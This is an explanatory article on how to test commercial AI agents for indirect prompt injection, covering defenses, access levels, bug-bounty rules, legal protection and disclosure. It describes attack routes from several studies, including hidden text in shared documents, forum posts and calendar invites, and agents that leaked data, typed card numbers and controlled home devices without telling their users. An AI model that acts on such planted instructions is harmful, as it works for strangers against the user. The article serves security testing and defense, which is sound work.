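# Testing commercial AI agents for indirect prompt injection, with and without access to their logs

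## Indirect prompt injection and the levels of access a tester can have

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. Companies sell agents that browse the web, write code, sort email and work through office files. Much of what these agents read comes from strangers. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content that an agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user.

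*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the person attacking a language model was also the one typing to it. Greshake and colleagues instead placed text invisible to human visitors on web pages, and found that it could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open beside the chat.

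### One request, step by step

An agent product is a language model sold together with its instructions, tools, filters, memory and approval steps. The language model is called the underlying model, and developers can often rent it separately through a programming interface. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into those that fetch information, such as opening a file, and those that change something, such as sending an email. The attack described below needs one tool of each kind.

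For example, a purchasing manager might ask an agent to check a supplier list for missing tax numbers. The list is a shared document that suppliers can edit. One of them has added an instruction in hidden text that any assistant handling the file should email the supplier records to an outside address.

The product first joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the manager's message into one long text. The model continues that text with a tool call, which is a request to run a function with certain arguments. In this case, the function is "open document" and the argument is the name of the list. The model cannot open anything itself, so the surrounding software detects the call, runs it and appends the document's contents, including the hidden line, to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text.

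If the injection fails, the model now writes an answer naming the four suppliers without a tax number. If it works, the model produces a second tool call, "send email", with the records in the body and the outside address as the recipient. The software sends the email and appends a confirmation. The model then finishes its original task and names the same four suppliers, so the manager gets a correct answer with no sign of the email.

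In this example, the hidden line is the injected text, and the document is the surface, the channel through which injected text reaches the agent. OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as surfaces for its Atlas browser agent. The attack goal is the specific action the injected text is meant to cause, here sending the records to that address. The trace is the ordered record of what the agent read, which tools it called with which arguments, and what those calls returned.

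A tester who reproduces the attack plays both manager and supplier, using invented records and their own mailbox. One record contains a canary, a made-up value that exists nowhere else, such as a supplier name. If the canary appears in the mailbox, the data has leaked. Some attacks have goals other than leaking data. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, counts an attack as successful if the model reveals a protected canary, emits a particular marker word, or picks a forbidden action.

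### Instructions and data in one stream

The manager's question, the developer's instructions and the supplier's hidden line reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, represents the model's input as a triple (s, u, d), where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data, which covers documents, web pages and tool results. The model is supposed to follow s and u and treat d only as content. A direct injection puts the attacker's text into u, and an indirect injection puts it into d.

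Nothing in a language model enforces that division. The US standards agency NIST (2025) writes that generative models "combine the data and instruction channels". The problem looks similar to SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries so that the database never treats the user's text as a command. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model offers no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He therefore doubts that anyone will stop prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers stopped SQL injection.

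Developers train models to give some inputs more authority than others. In vendors' published rules, as summarised by Damianakis and Psounis, the provider's system prompt outranks the user, while documents, web pages and tool results have no authority. This training can be effective. The Decoder reported no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios on browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a different test, from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers' success rate against the same model was 2.0% after 15 attempts. These rates are low, but properly written database queries prevent SQL injection entirely.

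Direct and indirect injection also differ in who attacks and who is harmed. In a direct injection the user is the attacker, for instance someone trying to talk a shop's chatbot out of its rules. NIST points out that a third party carries out an indirect injection and that the user is often harmed. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening tool approves it. A tester who types hostile instructions into the chat box is therefore testing direct injection. To test indirect injection, the tester has to make an honest request as the user and plant the hostile text somewhere else, as a third party would.

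Indirect prompt injection also differs from a jailbreak, which tries to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. Emailing a supplier list is an ordinary task for an office agent, and it is a problem here only because the request came from the wrong person.

### What can stop the attack

Up to five defenses can stop the hidden line from producing the outgoing email, and only the first is part of the underlying model. A model trained on many such attacks may ignore the line or mention it to the manager. An input filter may remove the line before the model sees the document. Tool permissions may prevent the agent from sending mail, or restrict it to addresses inside the company. An approval step may require the manager to approve the draft email before the agent sends it. An output filter may block supplier records from being sent to an unknown address.

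Google's Chrome browser has a version of each. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Google trains its Gemini model on known attacks and runs a classifier on every page the agent reads. The design limits which sites the agent may read and which it may act on, and the agent is meant to ask the user before it buys something or sends a message. A second model can veto each proposed action. It receives only metadata about the action, never the raw page, so a page cannot corrupt it directly. Parker adds that the first release has a simpler version of the site limits than the design calls for, which is a good reason to test the released product rather than rely on the company's description of it.

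Companies rely on some layers of defence more than others. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most known attacks on ChatGPT fail because training leads the agent to refuse. When an attack gets through, another check looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to a third party, and either asks the user or blocks it. OpenAI has less confidence in input filters, because recognising a well-made injection is about as hard as recognising a lie. Kim and colleagues also find that model-based filters often fail against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after seeing how the target or its defences respond.

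Testers report how often an attack gets through all this as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = successes ÷ trials

If a tester runs the supplier-list request 50 times and the records reach the outside mailbox in 6 of those runs, the rate is 12%. The rate can fall between 0% and 100% because a model's output varies from run to run. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time with one user request. A rate means little unless the reader knows whether each trial was a single run or a whole scenario in which the attacker had many tries. Mistakes in deciding which trials succeeded also affect the rate, including mistakes by a judge model, which is a language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the attack succeeded.

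A measured success rate also covers only the injected texts that somebody tried, so a low rate for ten texts doesn't rule out that an eleventh would work better. Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's aim as the highest probability of success over all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^250 texts of 50 tokens, so no tester can get near that maximum by brute force.

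Attackers' success against an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, depended heavily on the model's environment and safeguards. VentureBeat reported the results from the model's system card, the document of test results that Anthropic published in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, they never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

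So a tester who sends the supplier list straight to the underlying model measures the first obstacle and misses the other four. This can overstate the risk, because the product may block an email that the bare model would have sent. It can also understate the risk, because the product may open a route that the bare model lacks. For example, Kim and colleagues describe interfaces that automatically load any web address in the model's answer, so an address containing private data leaks that data without any "send email" call. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, makes the stronger argument that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. That argument depends on dividing the agent into cleanly separate layers, and real products may be messier. Whether or not it holds, the practical advice is to test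 the whole product.

### What the tester can see

Testing the whole product may not show why an attack failed. If the outside mailbox stays empty, the model may have ignored the hidden line, a filter may have removed it, or the model may have tried to send the records but lacked permission. A company would want to know which, because in the last case the model fell for the attack and a single setting stopped the data from being sent. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the general point that someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study a system's filters separately from the rest. What a tester can conclude depends on which of the following levels of access they have.

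| Access | What it reveals in the supplier-list test | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Whether the reply looks odd or mentions the hidden line; a silent email leaves no sign | Any user |
| Visible steps on screen | The actions that the developer chose to display, and any request for approval | Any user of a product with such a display |
| Effects in the tester's own accounts | Whether the email left, where it went and whether it held the canary; usually nothing about attempts that failed | Anyone who sets up the accounts at both ends |
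| Tool-call logs | Which tools the agent called, with what arguments and results; often also calls that a later check blocked | The vendor, many companies that deploy the agent, and people who run an agent on their own machine and record it |
| Source code of the client | How the program on the user's machine builds the model's input and which checks run there; nothing about checks on the vendor's servers | The vendor, or everyone if the code is public |
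| Model weights | The model's internal computation; nothing about the filters, permissions and approvals around it | The vendor, or everyone for open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma |

The weights in the last row are the numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's output. A real attacker often has less access than any user. The supplier in the example never sees the manager's screen and learns that the attack worked only when the mail arrives.

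A black-box test gives the tester only what a user or an outside party could see, which covers the first three rows. A grey-box test adds some of the agent's internal activity, usually its tool calls, but not the weights. A white-box test gives access to the weights, the code and the settings. In practice, access doesn't always match these levels. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call the levels idealised and mention investigators who hold logs without the system prompt, or weights without the training data. Testers can also use one kind of access to gain another. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, modified agents so that each run recorded its sequence of tool calls. Their targets included Google's coding agent Gemini CLI.

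Zhang and colleagues call this recording of tool calls grey-box testing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" in nearly the same way, for access to the logs, prompts and tool-call traces that a company has when it deploys somebody else's model. Model auditors tend to mean something different. Casper and colleagues use the term for partial access to a model's internals, such as its neuron activations or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and they put source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, follow that usage and sometimes allow a black-box tester to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies chain of thought as grey-box. *On Understanding, Identifying,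 and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends the term to any partial information, including documentation.

For an agent product, the tool-call sense is the useful one, because a tester can usually learn from a log of tool calls, but not from word probabilities, whether the supplier records left the company. People disagree about how much of this access an audit needs. In practice, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, outsiders get what the developer decides to give them.

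"Black-box" can also mislead because it may describe only the attacker's access and not the evaluator's. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) uses the label because the program that writes its attacks has no access to the model's internals. But that program receives the user's request and descriptions of the agent's tools, and the evaluators may consult execution records to judge whether an action went through. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) limits its black-box attacker to sending queries and reading replies, but assumes the attacker knows the agent's full prompt templates and tool definitions. A supplier with edit rights to a shared list would rarely know any of that. To compare two black-box results, a reader needs to know what information the attacker had when writing the injected text and what the evaluator could see when judging whether it worked.

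## Setting the scope, getting permission and reporting flaws

A finding such as "the agent leaked the supplier list in 6 of 50 runs" applies to one combination of product, account, settings and attacker. The tester picks that combination before the first run, and the choice can determine the result, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Choosing the product, the attacker and the goal

A brand name rarely identifies a product precisely enough to test. When Microsoft ran a bounty for its 365 Copilot assistant in early 2026, it listed eleven versions, including Copilot in Outlook, in Teams and on phones. It accepted only flaws a researcher could reproduce on the latest version with a work or school account. A tester needs to be just as specific, and should also record the date, the subscription plan, the chosen model and any settings an administrator controls. The vendor can change a hosted product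 overnight, and nobody outside the company can then go back to the earlier version.

Testers should plant the injection somewhere a stranger could write. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes demonstrations that the security firm Zenity gave in August 2025. Zenity reached Salesforce's sales agent by filling in an enquiry form on the victim's website, the coding tool Cursor through a ticket in the issue tracker Jira, and ChatGPT through a shared Google document. Anyone on the internet can fill in a public form, but filing a Jira ticket may require an account at the company, unless its help desk turns customers' emails into tickets. An attack that works only through an internal wiki is limited to disloyal employees and people using stolen accounts, a much smaller group of attackers.

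The user's actions in the test also need to be realistic. Zenity's Salesforce attack took effect when a sales representative asked for their latest cases, which sales representatives do all the time. An attack that needs the user to open an obscure file and ask an odd question about it may succeed in every run but threaten hardly anyone. Under Microsoft's Copilot rules, flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions" typically earn no reward.

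Testers also have to decide what the attacker knows. Damianakis and Psounis assume an attacker who knows whether the target is a chatbot, an assistant or an agent, but not the exact text of its system prompt. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of Google's Gemini assistants, uses a four-point scale for what the attacker needs: only public information, the victim's email address, the victim's password, or the assistant's implementation. The supplier in the running example needs little more than an email address. Whatever a tester learns by buying an ordinary subscription also counts as public, since an attacker could buy one too. It is still reasonable to test with an attacker who has the full system prompt, but that measures how well the agent resists attacks by an insider or after a leak.

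Attack goals differ in how much they would harm a victim. 0DIN, a Mozilla bounty scheme that covers several companies' agents, offers $2,500 to $7,500 for an attack that makes an application change or delete data without permission, and $5,000 to $15,000 for one that makes it run commands. Many tests use a less harmful goal, such as getting the agent to print a marker word. That shows that the injected text influenced the model, but an agent that prints a word on a stranger's instruction may still refuse to email the supplier records, or a filter may stop the email. The success rate for the marker word therefore can't be used as the rate of data theft. Damianakis and Psounis report a rule of thumb that helps with choosing targets. Practitioners assume that an agent is unsafe if it combines private data, content from strangers and a way to send data out, however its model behaves.

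Safeguard settings can greatly affect how serious a flaw is, so it makes sense to test the defaults first, then change one setting at a time and report each result separately. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw in Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, that involved no injected text but let another extension forge a user's click. Constantin reports that the security firm that found the flaw rated it high under the default settings and critical once the user had switched on "Act without asking". Vendors may also reject results that depend on a weakened setting. Anthropic's public bounty policy of 7 May 2026 makes users responsible for what follows when they let its coding agent, Claude Code, accept edits automatically.

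Approval steps complicate testing because the tester plays the user and knows that an attack is coming. Approving every request measures the product as though it had no approval step, while refusing every suspicious request assumes a very alert user. A better approach is to count how often the agent reached the approval step and how often it acted without one, without assuming what a real user would have clicked.

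### Keeping other people out of the test

In the supplier-list test, the tester plays both manager and supplier and uses invented records, so no one else's data is involved. Nassi and colleagues likewise ran all their attacks on their own Gemini accounts. Under Anthropic's policy, researchers must not compromise anyone else's account, must stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, and must not "exfiltrate, download, or otherwise retain" data they collect. Read literally, the last rule could forbid the test itself, which tries to get a canary sent to the tester's own mailbox. Using invented data removes the harm but doesn't settle whether the rule allows the test, so it is worth writing to Anthropic's bounty address before starting.

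Tests in public places are harder to contain, because a stranger's agent may be the first to read text injected into a forum or public code repository. A tester can avoid this by using a private repository or an unlinked page on their own server, where the access log will show any unexpected visitors. The tester can also write the attack goal around an invented record that exists only in the test account, so other agents would have nothing to send. After the test, the tester should take the page down.

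Testing an agent that connects to outside services can involve other companies' systems. For its Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) requires tests involving MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools) to comply with the terms of any third party. Microsoft warns in its *Bounty Program Guidelines* (terms dated 20 November 2026) that it can't authorise research on anybody else's systems. So a test that sends text through Jira into a Microsoft agent may need permission from two companies.

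Some vendors also want to recognise tests. Microsoft asked Copilot researchers to include "MSOBB" in their account names where possible. Anthropic requires researchers to use an email address from HackerOne, which hosts its bounty, and to add a header with their HackerOne name to each request. Labels can also help the tester, because Microsoft reserves the right to respond to anything on its networks that looks malicious. If a vendor blocks an account halfway through a series of runs, the tester is left with an incomplete sample.

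These precautions make the test less like a real attack, so it may overstate or understate the risk. An agent can find the injected message more easily in a new mailbox with ten messages than in a real manager's mailbox, which may have 50,000, so the test may overstate the risk. The new account also has no history with the supplier, so a filter may reject mail from a newly registered domain that it would have accepted from a familiar business partner. In that case, the test understates the risk. Testing with an unlinked web page can't show whether the agent would have found the page by searching. Labelled accounts also let a vendor treat testers differently from customers. None of the rules described here suggest that vendors do so, but an outsider would have trouble detecting it.

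A company that wants to test its own deployment can avoid some of these problems by using a separate tenancy, a walled-off area of the vendor's service for one organisation. It can copy its real settings there and add a realistic volume of invented mail. The company's consent covers its own staff and data, but not the vendor's servers.

### What the bounty programmes cover

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Vendors also use it to state which research they expect, and sometimes which research they promise not to punish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish rules relevant to agents. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google’s dedicated programme for AI flaws, and OODA Loop’s *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives examples of what qualifies.

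| Programme and date | Position on indirect prompt injection | Out of scope or usually unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, 25 March 2026 | Covered if a third party's text hijacks a user's agent into a harmful action or a leak at least 50% of the time (OpenAI) | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable harm |
| Anthropic public bounty, 7 May 2026 | Not named; the programme is for flaws in infrastructure and code (Anthropic) | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations; social engineering |
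| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program, 6 October 2025 | Examples include unlocking a door and sending an email summary to the attacker (OODA Loop) | Content problems, which go to the feedback button in the product (Kotsovinos and Flynn) |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in one event | Covered at "critical" or "important" severity (Microsoft) | Injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker; leaks of the system prompt; insecure agents that users built |

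OpenAI's 50% threshold excludes attacks that would worry most customers. The earlier supplier-list attack worked in 12% of runs, so it would not qualify. Yet an attacker who sent it to 20 similar companies would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.88²⁰). The threshold makes sense for a team that has to reproduce each report before paying for it, but it should not define acceptable risk. The announcement also gives no minimum number of runs, and 2 successes out of 3 would be weak evidence that the true rate exceeds 50%.

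Anthropic's position is less clear. The February 2025 version of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", and its newer bounty policy excludes issues with the content of a model's responses. That could cover injections, since they work through a model's response. But Anthropic has paid for at least one injection that leaked credentials, which suggests that it considers the consequence. It also runs a separate, application-only bounty for model safety, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which makes it a poor fit for anyone who intends to publish.

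Press accounts conflict on whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists "prompt injections" as out of scope, while OODA Loop gives two of them as examples of what Google wants. The likeliest explanation is that Google excludes injections that users type into their own session. That would fit Google's older rules, which accepted injections that are invisible to victims and change the state of their accounts (Google, 2023). The right programme can also depend on the product. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs, and direct those reports to another Google programme.

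Vendors have practical reasons for these limits. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the feedback button captures the model version and the user's context, which Google's teams need to diagnose a content problem and retrain the model. The volume of reports is another reason. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes complaints from large technology companies that poorly researched, AI-generated reports are making the real ones harder to find. GitHub responded to this problem by splitting its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic now closes theoretical reports written by AI and demands a working proof of concept. OpenAI, meanwhile, has raised its top reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top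 bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Even a generous bounty is a bad way to fund an audit, because it pays only for the first report of a new flaw. A tester earns nothing for a careful measurement that finds no flaws, or for showing that a known attack still works in 5% of runs. Microsoft also tends not to pay for reports of a pattern of flaws while it is working on a broad fix, although customers are exposed in the meantime. A bounty from an outside body such as 0DIN does not give the tester permission to attack another company's product.

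### Legal protection and its limits

In the United States, the main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the second part covers people who enter areas of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they were allowed to see. A tester who emails injected text to their own agent probably doesn't enter a closed area, but this is much less clear if the text makes the agent run commands on the vendor's servers.

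The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). That policy guides federal prosecutors, but it doesn't stop a company from suing under the Act.

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function in order to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. Consent from whoever controls the access makes it authorised. Parliament wrote the Act without a defence for good-faith research, and groups such as the CyberUp Campaign have pressed for one. Written permission from the vendor therefore gives a British tester better legal protection than good intentions do.

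A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. These promises vary in strength. Microsoft treats research that complies with its policy as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also waives conflicting restrictions in its other site policies, which protects researchers whose tests break a product's terms of service without breaking the law. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research, but in its bounty policy it does not describe the research as authorised, waive its terms of service or protect researchers from losing their accounts. Both companies keep the sole right to decide who acted in good faith.

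Another condition of Anthropic's promise is that researchers test for the "sole purpose" of finding a potential vulnerability and reporting it to Anthropic. An auditor whose client wants a comparison of four vendors and an academic who plans to publish a success rate both have a further purpose. Anthropic may well not object to either, but the text doesn't clearly protect them. The best remedy is a written agreement that names the accounts, dates, surfaces and publication plan.

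Researchers want broader promises partly because much AI research looks for unwanted behaviour that isn't a conventional security flaw. HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced in January 2026, is a framework that companies can adopt to cover such work. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for security research. Adoption is voluntary, so a tester has to check whether the vendor has adopted it. New legislation may not fill the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that ten US state bills on advanced AI regulate developers but contain no safe harbour for security research done with AI's help. Many injection tests would count as such research, since testers often use one model to write attacks and another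 to judge the transcripts.

Vendors have the strongest case for limiting their promises to researchers where other people could get hurt. A promise that covered every self-described researcher would also cover somebody who read customers' mail and called it a test. Microsoft has a narrower problem because it can't waive the rights of third parties. It does offer to withhold a researcher's identity from an affected company, and to share details of the flaw only if that company commits in writing not to take legal action. If a third party sues anyway, Microsoft will make it known that the researcher followed its policy, but it won't pay for the defence.

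### Reporting a flaw that the vendor can repair silently

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor repairs it, and the two publish afterwards. Customers who install the software themselves learn from the publication that they need to update. The vendor of a hosted agent makes the repair on its own servers for every customer at once, so the flaw can disappear without any customer learning that it existed. Customers still learn from publication that they were exposed, for how long, and which logs to check.

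The process worked for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider sent an employee an email containing injected text. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and put data from those documents into a web address, which the employee's software loaded automatically. Damianakis and Psounis call this a "zero-click" attack, meaning the victim never had to open the email or follow a link.

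Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Aim Labs published its own account. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. The severity score reflects how easily an attacker could reach the flaw and how much damage could follow, but it doesn't measure how often an attack email would have worked.

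A CVE number is a public identifier that security teams and scanning software use to track a single flaw. Large vendors usually decide whether a flaw in their own product gets one. Since June 2024, Microsoft has issued them for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to take any action, and that policy covered EchoLeak.

Other injection flaws of similar severity have received no CVE number. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan used injected text to steal keys through three coding agents connected to GitHub. Anthropic received the report on its agent in October 2025 and rated the flaw 9.4, slightly above EchoLeak. It paid Guan $100 and added a warning to its documentation. Under its current policy, Anthropic pays the same amount for reports that lead to documentation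 changes, whereas Microsoft's rules exclude such reports from payment. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first replied that it knew of the issue and could not reproduce it, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the three companies published an advisory either.

Customers needed to hear about these flaws more than customers affected by EchoLeak did. Users of the GitHub integrations can stay on an old version, and Guan objects that without an identifier no scanner will warn them. The Next Web gives the main reason for treating injection differently, which is that it comes more from the model's behaviour than from a faulty line of code, and the available defences are only partial, so there may be no repaired version to point to. That is true of the weakness in general, but it is a poor reason to stay silent about a specific way that a product leaked keys, and Microsoft gave EchoLeak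 an identifier despite the same underlying weakness. Vendors can also confirm a repair more informally. Salesforce told a news site that it had fixed Zenity's attack on 11 July 2025, but customers who don't read that site could miss the news.

Researchers and vendors clash mostly over when to publish. Google asked Nassi and colleagues for 90 days. Anthropic asks researchers to tell nobody until it gives written permission, and its policy sets no deadline for giving it. Microsoft bars researchers from disclosing a flaw until it is repaired, even in papers under review. They must then wait another 30 days before releasing exploit code or details that would make attacks easier. A researcher who imposes a deadline for the repair loses the bounty. The 30-day wait clearly makes sense for installed software, because customers need time to update. The case is weaker for a hosted agent, though a delay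 can still help if a slightly altered attack gets past the repair.

Submitting a flaw to Microsoft's programme means accepting its terms, so an auditor who has promised a client a publication date should resolve any conflict between the two before submitting. The evidence also has to be complete by then, because nobody outside the company can reproduce the original result after a silent repair. The report needs the exact time of each run, the settings, the injected text, the user's request and any available trace. Microsoft asked Copilot researchers for the conversation's identifier, which lets its engineers find the run in their own records. Repeating the test after the repair shows only whether that particular attack still works.

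## Testing by hand through the product's ordinary interface

A tester who has an account, permission and a fixed target can start with nothing more than the product itself. In the supplier-list example, the basic black-box procedure has five steps:

1. Open a test account and fill it with invented records, one of which contains the canary.
2. From a second account that also belongs to the tester, share a supplier list with the injected text in it.
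3. Give the agent an ordinary request in the manager's name, such as the check for missing tax numbers.
4. Look for an effect outside the agent, here an email carrying the canary, and save the evidence with the exact time.
5. Make the same request again with a clean list, identical except that it lacks the injected text.

Testing should include a page with no planted instructions, because agents sometimes leak data without an attacker. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a web page that displayed another site's page inside a frame. They asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box on it. The agent put private data from the framed page into the text box in every run, although nobody had planted any instructions. A tester who had planted instructions and never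 tried the clean page would have reported an attack success rate of 100%.

The clean run also shows whether the agent can do the job. If it can't open the supplier list, the outside mailbox stays empty with or without the injected text, and the test doesn't measure how the agent responds to injection. It also helps to ask the agent openly, as the manager, to email one invented record to the outside address. If a setting blocks that email, an empty mailbox is little evidence of how the model treats injected text.

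Each run needs a new conversation and a cleared memory, because an instruction left over from run 3 could cause a success in run 4. Gemini keeps saved facts between conversations, and browser agents keep a history of the pages they have read during a task. The tester should also keep watching after the first reply. In several of Nassi and colleagues' attacks on Gemini, the harmful action came only after the user's next message, so a tester who stopped at the first reply would have recorded the attack as a failure.

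Step 4 depends heavily on where the agent runs. With a hosted agent, nearly everything between the request and the effect happens on the vendor's servers, where the tester can't see it. A coding tool edits files and runs commands on the tester's own machine, so the tester can record each command, compare the files before and after, and restore the machine to the same state for the next run. They can also keep the installer for an old version, but that doesn't preserve the whole product, because the model usually runs on the vendor's servers.

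### An early test with ten runs per goal

*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first studies to measure how often attacks succeeded in hand tests of a commercial agent. Its results date from February 2025 and are now out of date. The main target was Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that operated a Linux computer. The attacks reached the agent through a Reddit post that led to a website the researchers had built. They tried to make the agent do three things: type the user's card number into a form, download and run an untrustworthy file, and email the user's relatives to ask for money. Each attack succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs.

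The researchers tried to keep other people out of the test. They wrote their posts about an invented refrigerator brand that hardly any real shopper would search for, used a form that saved nothing anyone entered, and avoided busy forums. Because of these precautions, the study doesn't show how often an agent would come across such a post. The researchers measured success only after the agent had reached the post, so 10 out of 10 is the success rate after exposure.

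In another set of 10 runs, Li and colleagues gave the agent the address of the fake shop directly, and it never handed over the card number. They conclude that the attack depended on the agent's trust in an established platform. That may be right, but the agent also no longer saw the text in the post, so the comparison changed two things at once. The runs do show why a tester should follow the whole route an attacker would use, since testing only the shop page would have given a success rate of zero.

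The set-up also made the attacks easier than they would be in many real deployments. The researchers put the private data in the agent's standing instructions, along with the mailbox password for the email test, because the product had no way to log in beforehand. In the download test, the task already involved installing a VPN, a program for private browsing, so the agent had to download and run some file. Its mistake was downloading the file from a site that the researchers had deliberately made look suspicious. A clean run of that test would have to record which file the agent chose, since the agent would probably download one with or without the attack.

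Li and colleagues also attacked MultiOn, an agent that worked inside the user's browser. They report several successes but no success rates, because the company disabled the product before they began counting.

### The Gemini study and Google's repairs

In a study published in August 2025, Nassi and colleagues tested the web version of Google's Gemini, its phone app and Google Assistant. They placed injections in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, and the user then usually asked about the week's meetings or recent emails. Attacks deleted a calendar event, streamed the user's video to the attacker over Zoom, and sent the titles of six meetings to the attacker's server. In the researchers' own home, the assistant also opened a window, switched on a boiler and turned on the lights.

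An outsider can record all of these effects without Google's help. The leaked titles appeared in the log of a server that the researchers controlled, and they filmed the assistant and the devices and put the videos online. Even without the trace, a leaked email subject in a server log is strong evidence that the product could be made to leak.

However, the researchers don't report success rates or how many times they tried each attack. A video of one success could show an attack that works every time or one that works once in thirty tries. For three of the paper's 14 scenarios, the researchers also rely more on argument than on new tests. They infer that phishing is possible from a test in which the assistant recommended a link, cite someone else's demonstration of planting false information in Gemini's memory, and reason from the email leak that a self-spreading attack would be possible.

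They then scored each scenario for risk, using a method adapted from car security, and rated 10 of the 14 as high or worse. The score combines the possible damage with a likelihood, which is the average of six factors: the equipment, skill, knowledge and preparation time an attacker needs, how often the opportunity arises, and how much the user has to do. None of these factors measures how often the attack succeeds, so an attack that usually failed could still count as "very likely". The likelihood is better read as a measure of how easy an attack is to attempt.

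A Google Calendar setting determines whether a stranger's invitation reaches the user's calendar. Users can have invitations added from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond to the email. Nassi and colleagues argue that most people keep the default, and that a former friend or a colleague may count as a known sender anyway. Both points are plausible, but Nassi and colleagues give no data on how many users have each setting. Testers who use calendar invitations should record the setting.

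The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and met with the company online on 6 March. On 26 June, Google asked them to include its reply in the paper. In it, Google lists three main changes: Gemini would ask for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, it would handle suspicious links more strictly, and a classifier would filter out malicious instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks "along with numerous variations" and that this confirmed the fixes were robust. It also calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them.

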